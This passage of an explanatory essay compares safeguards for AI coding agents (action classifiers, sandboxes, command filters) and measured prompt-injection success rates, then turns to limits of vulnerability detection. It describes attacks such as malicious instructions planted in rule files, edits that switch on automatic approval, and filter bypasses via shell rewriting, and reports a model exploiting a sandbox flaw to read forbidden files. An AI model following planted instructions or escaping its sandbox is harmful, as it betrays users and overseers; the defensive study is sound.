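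When a classifier fails to apply a rule it never received, the harm can still be real, as when an agent deletes a colleague's files after a vague request. Anthropic's own policy also covers this situation. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name, auto mode should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job. By this standard, many of the misses are still failures, and some of the "wrong" blocks are correct, because the agent guessed the right target but had no permission to guess.

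The agents also behaved better when they were given the rules. In 384 new runs with the rules included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-bounds action. This result is optimistic because the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and real users would leave some out or get them wrong. Still, developers are likely to gain more from stating which files, branches or services an agent may touch than from switching to a better classifier.

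The verdicts also changed from one round to the next. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Small differences between products in tests of this size are therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

### Commands that hide their effects

A classifier with clear rules can still fail if it can't tell what a command will affect. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on this using the same procedure. Even with explicit rules, the models missed 60% of out-of-bounds job cancellations when they couldn't see earlier output, compared with 4% when they could.

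This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that tool results made its classifier worse, but Anthropic added the agent's prose at the same time, and its test cases may seldom have depended on looking up a target. Yang and colleagues put no hostile text in the output that the models read. Tool results probably help a classifier identify targets but also give attackers a way to influence it. Anthropic's later approach of supplying selected facts, such as whether a repository is public, gets some of the benefit with less of that risk.

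Scripts raise a similar difficulty. `make clean` is a common command for removing temporary build files, but what it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. If the agent wrote that file during the session, its contents are in the tool calls and the classifier can use them. If the file already existed, the classifier receives only the command.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a project file, each paired with a safe twin that has the same request and command. Auto mode let the harm happen in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers had replaced Anthropic's classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so this isn't the accuracy of the product as sold. But any model would have the same difficulty telling a dangerous command from its safe twin if it received identical text for both.

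Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A model then judges a summary of those effects. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper wrongly blocked 2.0% of the safe twins, compared with 3.9% for the built-in classifier.

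Evidence from running the command mattered more than extra caution. When Wu and colleagues gave the same judge the full conversation without a record of the command's effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Caper's main limit is that it can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it has to run commands with the network cut off. A malicious tool could also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions, which the researchers did not test.

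### Codex and Cursor

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent in Codex, also called Auto-review, receives tool results and the coding agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks. This information should help it identify what an action targets, but also exposes it to planted text and the coding agent's arguments.

Trębacz and colleagues published the following results in April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4:

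| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overreach denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic injections denied: running outside code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |

The 99.1% comes from requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved, which suggests a false-positive rate of 0.9%. But this assumes the staff were right to approve them. The study of paid testers shows how unreliable approvals can be, so some of the denials may have been correct. The rate also applies only to requests to leave the sandbox, so it isn't comparable with the 0.4% for Claude Code.

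Codex's 90.3% recall and Claude Code's 83% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's cases of overreach were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Anthropic's classifier did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses in the last row to actions that were not serious enough to block, and report that researchers often agreed. In red-teaming, they also found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command.

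The tests by Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, though they had Codex review commands inside the sandbox that would normally run unchecked. They also found a weakness in Codex's reviewer, which rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. When the requests included explicit rules, the reviewer blocked all 46 high-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, but approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions with the same rating. In nearly all of those approvals, its explanation cited the action's small scale or reversibility.

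In Cursor's version, also called Auto-review, calls on an approved list run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest, according to the company's *Run Modes*. Cursor says the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews but gives no figure for how many of those blocks were right, so the rate doesn't measure accuracy. Cursor also reruns test cases to find those in which the verdict keeps changing. Its *Auto-review Run Mode* warns that the classifier wrongly approves some actions and wrongly blocks others, and that it is not a security boundary.

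### Permission that no task needs

A test that records only what an agent did can't show what else the classifier would have allowed. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured this on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier. For each task they generated tool calls that it didn't require, such as a payment to the wrong account, and recorded whether each defence would allow them. Their leakage score weights each unneeded call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money:

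leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls tested

They tested auto mode and four research systems, all using Claude Sonnet 5 to make or prepare the decisions:

| System | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 5% | −11 |
| CaMeL | 9% | 32% | −22 |
| Progent | 10% | 13% | 0 |
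| AC4A | 11% | 29% | −35 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30% | 1–3% | −3 |

Auto mode was by far the most permissive. A crude rule that allows every tool a task needs, on any account or file, would score 36%. But auto mode also refused the fewest legitimate calls, and only Progent caused a smaller drop in the number of tasks the agent completed.

All the systems used the same underlying model, so the model doesn't explain the difference. Permission Assistant also judges one call at a time, but it predicts whether the user would grant permission, while auto mode looks mainly for danger. Many unneeded calls aren't dangerous. For example, checking a bank balance when the task doesn't require it counts as leakage, though with a low weight. But auto mode also allowed some serious unneeded calls. It would have allowed every call needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks (13%), compared with 3% to 8% for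 the other systems. Those attacks would still have succeeded only if the agent followed the planted instructions.

The comparison is rough because the tasks involve banking, travel and office messages, while auto mode's policy was written for software projects. Sharma and colleagues could also score auto mode only on calls they got its agent to propose, which left out about a tenth of the set. Even so, Progent leaked a third as much as auto mode without reducing the number of tasks completed. Progent writes a list of permitted tools and targets for each task and updates it as results arrive. The list supplies some of the explicit limits missing from the requests in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

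## How often do planted instructions still succeed against a whole coding assistant?

A planted instruction does damage only if the model follows it, the filters let the resulting action through, and nothing else stops that action from working:

attack success rate = P(model follows) × P(filters miss, if it follows) × P(action works, if they miss)

Tests of a single filter estimate the middle term, while end-to-end tests measure the left-hand side, which is what a developer cares about. To learn how much the filter contributes to a low attack success rate, a tester also has to run the same attacks with the filter switched off.

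### Early products with approvals switched off

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large end-to-end tests of coding assistants. Its test framework, AIShellJack, contains 314 planted instructions, each meant to make the assistant run a particular malicious command. The commands cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers put each instruction in a rule file and asked the assistant to reorganise a project's code according to those rules. They tested the mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five open-source projects and let both products run commands without approval.

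Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the product, model and project. An attack counted as a success if the assistant ran a command that matched the malicious one, even if the command didn't achieve its purpose. A program did the matching, and it was right in 99.1% of the 339 results the researchers checked by hand. They also found that the assistant carried out the whole malicious action in about 90% of the successful attacks. If that share was the same for every product, model and project, counting only those attacks would lower the range to about 37% to 75%.

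Some successful attacks would have done little harm by themselves. Commands that gather information about the machine, such as listing its settings, succeeded 91% of the time in Cursor's automatic mode. Commands that send data out succeeded 56% of the time, though only nine of the 314 instructions were of this type. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a later review, misreports 84% as the rate for data theft and 41% as the rate for attacks that maintain access to the machine. Those figures are the highest and lowest success rates across products, models and projects.

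The attack success rate varied widely with the product the model ran in. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4 ran the malicious command 69% of the time in Cursor and 52% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were about 75% and 41%. In 45% of its runs, Copilot with Gemini ran only ordinary development commands. It may have detected the attack in those runs, or it may have done the task without detecting it.

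A smaller experiment used 20 of the instructions. When the researchers varied the user's request, 15 to 19 attacks succeeded each time. When they instead varied how the rule file presented the same malicious commands, 0 to 19 succeeded. Success rates therefore depend heavily on how well the tester writes the attacks.

The models in this test are long out of date. Rule files are also a hard case, because assistants are supposed to follow them.

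### The same attacks with and without a filter

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran newer attacks on Claude Code and Codex in the test that Anthropic commissioned. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful only if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing fraud or phishing for passwords. This standard is much stricter than AIShellJack's, so the difference between the two sets of success rates doesn't measure how much assistants improved in the year between the tests.

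| Product and model | Success with filter off | Success with filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

"Filter on" means auto mode for Claude Code and Auto-review for Codex. With the filters off, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the Claude models. Codex's filter would have had to stop 99.5% of the attacks that succeeded without it to match Claude Code with no filter. Most of the difference between the two products therefore comes from how well the models themselves resist injections.

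Codex's filter, a reviewing agent, still reduced successful attacks by 69%, from 137 in 720 attempts to 42. Some of that reduction may be due to Codex's sandbox, because the "full access" setting used for the attempts without the filter also removes the sandbox.

A 69% reduction is well below the 99.3% of synthetic injections that the reviewer denied in OpenAI's own test. But the Trajectory Labs scenarios also included fraud and phishing, and some took place in a browser, where a harmful step can look like an ordinary click.

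The test provides almost no information about Claude Code's filter. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, a 0.09% success rate is two successes in 2,160. Even if auto mode had no effect, another 2,160 independent attempts at that rate would produce no successes about 13% of the time. Apollo Research's test is better evidence because it inserted attacks directly into coding sessions, so the result didn't depend on the model following them.

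The comparison between companies is limited because Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. These attacks might transfer better to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on the older one. No model in the test faced attacks tuned against it, which a determined attacker would probably use.

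Trajectory Labs also connected both products to the Chrome browser with its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in browser tasks than in tasks where tools returned text, so a developer who uses Codex only in the terminal may face a lower risk than 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

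### One attack that usually works

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs, in trials of five runs each, in August 2026. Anthropic replied, in Rehberger's paraphrase, that auto mode relies on a "best-effort classifier" and is not a security guarantee.

Five runs give only a rough estimate, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. But even 23% is far above the rate in the Trajectory Labs test, which seems to be at most 4%.

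Both results can be true because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate over a fixed collection of attacks. Rehberger measured how often one attack, developed for this product, worked when repeated. Suppose only one attack in 1,000 works against an assistant, and it works 70% of the time. The average success rate over all 1,000 attacks would be 0.07%, but an attacker who had found the one that works would succeed 70% of the time.

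Action classifiers can also miss such attacks. A classifier that judges one action at a time can approve every step in a series, even if nobody would have approved the combined result. Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls, which should help, but not the text that prompted them.

The average success rate is the better guide to what happens when an assistant comes across an attack written for another product. The success rate of the best available attack matters more if someone is targeting users of a particular assistant, because one working attack on a popular web page can reach many of them. That attack stops working once the developer fixes the weakness, so the risk also depends on how quickly fixes arrive. Stand-alone detectors showed the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

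### Command filters that match text

Some agents use a much simpler filter, which compares each proposed command with a list of forbidden text patterns. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Adversa AI, which found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10 of 11 popular open-source agents. The survey covered agents that write code and agents that operate a computer.

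The filters failed because they check a command as plain text, while the shell, the program that runs the command, interprets and rewrites that text first. A command can therefore pass the filter and still do damage when it runs. Adding more patterns closes individual gaps but doesn't fix that mismatch. Some agents split the command into its parts before checking it, which helped but left gaps. Only one agent, Continue, blocked every bypass in the survey, using a check with several components.

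Lists of permitted commands can have gaps too. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in older versions of Cursor that let some built-in shell commands run even when the list was empty.

The figure of 10 out of 11 counts agents whose filter had at least one known gap. It is not an attack success rate, because an attacker would still have to get the model to propose a command that the filter misses. But a developer who relies on such a filter to catch a hijacked model has much less protection than they might expect from its list of forbidden commands.

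### Coding results in the system cards

AI companies also publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, taken from public contests and chosen because they worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, across coding, other tool use and control of a computer screen.

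| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 0.3% for coding alone and 4.1% when it controlled a screen. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% across task types, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Their rates for coding alone may be lower, as Fable 5.1's was. For OpenAI's models, the Trajectory Labs result is more relevant to coding assistants because it comes from Codex itself. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests.

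Gray Swan ran the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, so these figures mostly reflect the models' own resistance. The misuse classifiers were on, however, and passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8. This had little effect on the result, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Gray Swan tested other companies' models in their publicly available form, which may include extra safeguards.

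Scores on this benchmark also change when the attacks do. In July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same model's rate was higher in the September card, at 4.8%, most likely because the September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 also reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would be 56%. The true chance is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios, but a low rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

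The kind of task mattered even more for an earlier model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February 2026. When the same model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A coding assistant that also operates a browser may therefore be much easier to hijack than its coding results suggest.

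### What isolation adds

An attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until the model follows it and the filter allows the action. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both its injection detector and its action classifier, but an attack that reads like ordinary work and leads to ordinary-looking actions could pass both. The main advantage of isolation over another text filter is that rewriting the instruction doesn't change which files a sandbox protects or which addresses a network rule allows. Rehberger argues that the real boundary is isolation by the operating system, together with limits on outgoing network traffic.

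Dhuri (2026) tested a boundary of this kind with current coding agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. The agents worked on small projects with their permission prompts off, and some tasks gave them a reason to make a forbidden request to a simulated online service. In some runs, a gate in front of the service blocked requests on a fixed list, without using an AI model.

Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked every one. All five runs used OpenCode, an open-source agent, with a DeepSeek model. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused three of them.

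One group of tasks included a planted instruction to send an access token, a kind of password, to a particular address. The token reached that address in 2 of 15 runs without the gate and in none of 30 runs with it, although the gate blocked three requests.

These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and the runs without the gate also used a different instruction file. Dhuri also knew in advance which requests to forbid. In a real project, someone has to write that list, and it can't include any destination the agent needs for its work. An agent allowed to push code to a public repository could still leak a secret there.

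In the same study, Dhuri accidentally left access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four while inspecting its environment, but didn't use them in any request. Isolation also includes removing keys that a task doesn't need, which protects them even when the model, the filter and the network rules all fail. Liu and colleagues recommend isolating sensitive files for similar reasons.

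A sandbox also has to protect the assistant's own settings. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot where planted text could lead the assistant to turn on automatic approval of commands by editing a settings file. A sandbox that allows writes to the whole project may not prevent this if the settings are stored there.

Sandboxes can have flaws, and capable models may find them. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

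Isolation also does little about malicious calls that a hijacked assistant writes into source files. When Liu and colleagues tested this attack on Cursor, the code had malicious patterns in 277 of 314 cases (88%). A sandbox can contain such a program while the agent tests it, but the developer may later run it on a machine without those limits, so the malicious code has to be found before then.

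## Why is unsafe code hard to define for an automatic check?

To find bad code before anyone runs it, a checker needs a definition of "bad". A weakness is a risky pattern, such as a password left in a source file. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular system. Malicious code is code someone wrote to do harm.

A program can fit one of these definitions without fitting the others. If the password opens only a throwaway database on the developer's own machine, the code has a weakness but hardly a vulnerability. Ransomware can be well-written, correct code that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals. A backup tool might do the same, differing only in who holds the key and whether the owner agreed. As with dual-use requests, the code may not reveal its purpose.

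Someone can deliberately plant a vulnerability by writing the same code that a careless programmer would. A checker that looks for vulnerabilities can catch that code without working out whether anyone meant harm, so intent matters less when checking code than when filtering requests. But vulnerability is also hard to define in a form that a program can check.

### The same lines can be safe or unsafe

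This Python function looks up a customer's orders:

```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

It joins a fixed piece of text to its argument and sends the result to the database as a command. If `name` contains a quotation mark, the database treats what comes after it as part of the command. Anyone who controls `name` may therefore be able to change what the command does, for example so that it returns every customer's orders. This is SQL injection, CWE-89. Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on the rest of the system:

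| Where `name` comes from | Can an attacker exploit it? |
|---|---|
| A search box on a public website | Yes |
| The same search box, if the site rejects anything except letters | No |
| A fixed list of names inside the program | No |
| An analyst who already has full access to the database | Probably not, since the analyst gains nothing new |

The function is the same in every row, so a checker that reads only the function must give the same verdict each time. A checker that reads the whole program can do better by following the value from the search box to the query. However, if the function belongs to a library, the programs that call it may not exist yet. The last row depends on database permissions, which may not appear anywhere in the code. The right verdict can also change while the function stays the same, for instance if a company opens an internal tool to the public.

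This weakness has a simple fix that works in every row. In a parameterised query, the program sends the value separately, so the database never reads it as part of the command:

```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

A team could require this form everywhere. The checker would then flag some harmless code, but rewriting that code takes a few seconds and also fixes an ordinary bug, since the original version fails on names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien. Many other weaknesses have no fix this easy.

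### Rice's theorem

Even a checker that could read everything would face a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks. It states that if some programs have a particular property of behavior and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always correctly predicted whether program *p* finishes on input *x*. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program *p*, runs forever if `halts(p, p)` predicts that *p* will finish when given its own text, and stops otherwise. If D receives its own text, it finishes exactly when `halts` predicts that it won't, so `halts`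 can't always be right.

Now suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever sends out a password. To find out whether some program P finishes on an input *x*, a programmer could write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Simulate P on *x*, so that nothing P does has any effect outside the simulation.
2. Send out the password.

Q sends the password if and only if P finishes, so the checker's verdict on Q could be used to determine whether P finishes. Turing showed that no program can determine this in every case. The same construction works for other properties. If a program that runs forever lacks the property, step 2 runs a program that has it; otherwise, step 2 runs one that lacks it. In the second case, a verdict that Q has the property means that P runs forever.

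Any tool that always gives a verdict must therefore sometimes be wrong, either by missing a flaw or by reporting one that isn't there. Its designers can choose which error to accept. If the tool flags everything it can't prove safe, it will never miss the flaw it checks for, but it will raise false alarms. Reporting a flaw only after finding an input that triggers it avoids false alarms but misses some flaws. Designers can also let the tool return "don't know" instead of a verdict.

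The theorem does not set a minimum error rate for tools. The programs in the proof are artificial, and a checker could in principle be right about nearly all the programs that people and coding assistants write. A high error rate in a real scanner therefore needs another explanation.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, and it doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. "Every query in this project is parameterised" can be a rule about text, and a simple program can enforce it. Teams can often replace an undecidable question about behaviour with a stricter rule of this kind. The compiler for the Rust programming language does something similar by rejecting ordinary code whose use of memory it can't show to be safe. Programmers therefore have to rewrite some code that would have run perfectly well.

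Strictly, the theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in theory go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many to check in practice.

### Rules that the code does not contain

Rice's theorem assumes that someone has already defined the property exactly. For many security flaws, nobody has. Consider a function in a web application:

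```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return invoices.load(invoice_id)
```

Suppose an application lets any logged-in user read any invoice by supplying its number. In an accounting service with many customers, this is a serious leak caused by a missing authorisation check. In a small firm where all staff handle all invoices, it is intended. The code is complete and runs without error in both cases. The difference is the rule about who may see which invoices, and that rule may be written only in a contract or known only to the owner.

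Business-logic flaws are also hard to check for automatically because they depend on what the business intended. A shop's checkout code might accept the same discount voucher twice in one order. This is a flaw if the shop meant each voucher to work once, but a checker can't infer that intention from the arithmetic. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, list business-logic flaws and missing authorisation checks among the problems that pattern-based scanning rules cannot detect.

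Lunghi and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a scanner flags something the specification requires. In BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, each program has to accept connections on all of its machine's network addresses so that the tests can reach it. The scanner Semgrep has a rule that flags this setting because it can expose a server to outsiders. The rule makes sense for a program on a developer's laptop, but BaxBench programs run in isolated containers.

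Flaws that crash a program are easier to find than logic bugs, because a crash is almost never intended. A tester can feed a program millions of inputs and watch for crashes without knowing what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

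A language model can try to infer the missing rules. If 19 of a project's 20 functions for reading customer records check who owns the record, the twentieth probably should too. Comments, tests and documentation contain further clues. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. But an inferred rule is still a guess, and the twentieth function may omit the check on purpose because it is meant for administrators.

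Yang and colleagues found a similar result with action classifiers, which made far fewer errors when the request specified what the agent was allowed to touch. A coding assistant's user could similarly state who may read an invoice before the assistant writes the function. This would help both the model that writes the code and any model that checks it, but a scanner with fixed rules couldn't use the information.

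### How often experts agree

A checker could at least learn from expert verdicts if security were obvious to experts. Lunghi and colleagues tested this on 50 Python programs written by language models. Two software engineering experts, with seven and eight years of experience, independently marked each program as secure or not secure. They counted a program as secure if it contained no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

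They gave the same verdict on 33 programs. The full results, worked out from the published totals, were:

| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: not secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First expert: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Agreement of 66% sounds moderate, but two people who marked programs at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first expert marked 60% of the programs as secure and the second marked 34%. If their verdicts were unrelated, the chance that they would agree on any one program would be

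0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.468

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.361

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, 0.361 counts as "fair".

Most of the disagreement arose because the second expert was stricter. In 15 of the 17 disputed cases, the first expert accepted a program that the second rejected. The first accepted 30 programs and the second 17, so they would have disagreed on at least 13 even if they had ranked all 50 in the same order from safest to most dangerous. They may have seen the same risks but differed over how likely an attack had to be for a program to count as unsafe.

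Because the experts disagreed, a filter's measured accuracy depends on whose verdicts it is tested against. One expert judged 40% of the model's programs insecure, and the other judged 66% insecure. A scanner that exactly reproduced the first expert's verdicts would have a recall of 55% and a precision of 90% when measured against the second's. If the experts' roles were reversed, recall would be 90% and precision 55%.

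Lunghi and colleagues used a language model as the judge for their main experiment. Its verdicts matched those of the two experts on 74% and 72% of the programs, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Where the experts disagreed, the model's verdict matched one expert's in nine cases and the other's in eight. This agreement doesn't make the model's verdicts right, and they differed from the experts' shared verdict on five of the 33 programs on which the experts agreed.

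With only 50 programs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 52% to 78%. The benchmark's creators also selected the tasks behind these programs because scanners had flagged a model's solutions, so the programs probably included many borderline cases. Experts might agree more often about ordinary code.

Reviewers agree much more when the question is narrower. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers look for only one named CWE weakness in each program. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, had two security researchers decide whether a function was the source of a flaw that a particular patch had fixed. They could read the patch and, where one existed, the CVE report.

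| Study | Question | Items both reviewers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunghi and colleagues | Is this program secure for its task? | 50 | 0.36 |
| Risse and colleagues | Was this function the source of the flaw? | 300 | 0.64 |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Does this program contain this CWE weakness? | 108 | 0.94 |

The studies used different code and different reviewers, so the question may not explain the whole difference. The reviewers in the last study also discussed their disagreements, which may partly explain the 0.94. Still, the pattern is plausible because naming the weakness leaves reviewers with much less to decide about what counts as unsafe.

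However, the narrow question covers only some weaknesses, and Firouzi and Ghafari point out that a program they labelled secure may contain any number of others. A developer wants to know whether the program is safe to use, which is the question the experts agreed on least.

### Wrong labels and missing context in the datasets

Researchers who train models to detect vulnerabilities need thousands of labelled examples, far more than experts can review by hand. They usually get these examples from the history of open-source projects. They find a commit that fixed a security flaw and label the earlier version of every function it changed as vulnerable.

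Risse and colleagues checked these labels in three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, taking 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each. Only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 of the Devign ones and 65 of the DiverseVul ones were the source of a vulnerability. Of the 300 labels, 146 were wrong, and the reviewers could not decide on another three.

About half of the wrong labels (71) were on functions that changed only because of a fix elsewhere. For example, if a fix adds a size limit to one function, the programmer also has to edit every function that calls it. Another 41 came from changes that didn't fix a vulnerability. Most of these were in Devign, whose creators searched change descriptions for security-related words. The other 34 were on functions with unrelated edits, such as new comments or different spacing.

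An earlier study by Croft and colleagues found fewer errors in Devign, where at least 20% of labels were wrong. It included functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often correct, and it accepted a "vulnerable" label on a function that only called a vulnerable one. So even a dataset's error rate depends on what counts as a vulnerable function.

Risse and colleagues also found a larger problem that better labelling would not solve. None of the 151 functions that really were vulnerable could be identified as vulnerable from the function alone. One function, for example, divides by a number it receives as an argument, and the program crashes if that number is zero. To tell whether this can happen, a reader has to check whether other parts of the program ever pass in a zero.

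The researchers then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. Most of these functions are presumably harmless in the real programs they came from, but nobody could tell that from reading the function alone.

The figure of 151 out of 151 is partly due to how the reviewers assigned flaws. When a programmer could have fixed a flaw either in a function or in the code that calls it, the reviewers attributed it to the function, which makes dependence on context more common. The datasets also contain mostly C code, and the share of flaws that depend on context may be lower in other languages. Even so, Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine-learning detectors and found that 88% treated the task as classifying one function at a time.

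Many of those detectors nevertheless scored well. To see how this was possible, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word appeared in a function, with no information about the order of the words. They compared its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, with the best published result:

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
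|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Word counts can't show whether a caller ever passes a zero, so the classifier must have relied on incidental patterns, such as words typical of projects with many reported flaws. A high score on BigVul or Devign is therefore poor evidence that a detector can find vulnerabilities, though this doesn't prove that the more advanced detectors relied on such patterns too.

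In 2024, Ding and colleagues released PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labels, no duplicated functions, and test examples that are newer than its training examples. A model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68% on BigVul but only 3% on PrimeVul. The stricter labels may have caused some of this drop, but the other changes could also have contributed.

Unlike these detectors, current coding assistants can read the whole project, so they can look up every place that calls a function. This settles many cases that can't be decided from the function alone. The assistants may still not know how the company will deploy the program or who should have access to what.

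Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector could replace its yes-or-no verdict with a test case that exploits the flaw. A working test case removes most of the doubt about whether the flaw can be exploited in context, because anyone can run it against the real program. But if the detector produces no test case, the program may be safe or the detector may have missed a flaw.

### What a proof can settle

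Formal verification can show that a flaw is absent. Someone states a property mathematically, along with a model of how the computer behaves, and then proves that the program always has the property. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before. This used to be slow. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

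Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which took a few weeks. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass large numbers of automatically generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10^240 that are just 100 bytes long. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit.

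EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model's own reasoning.

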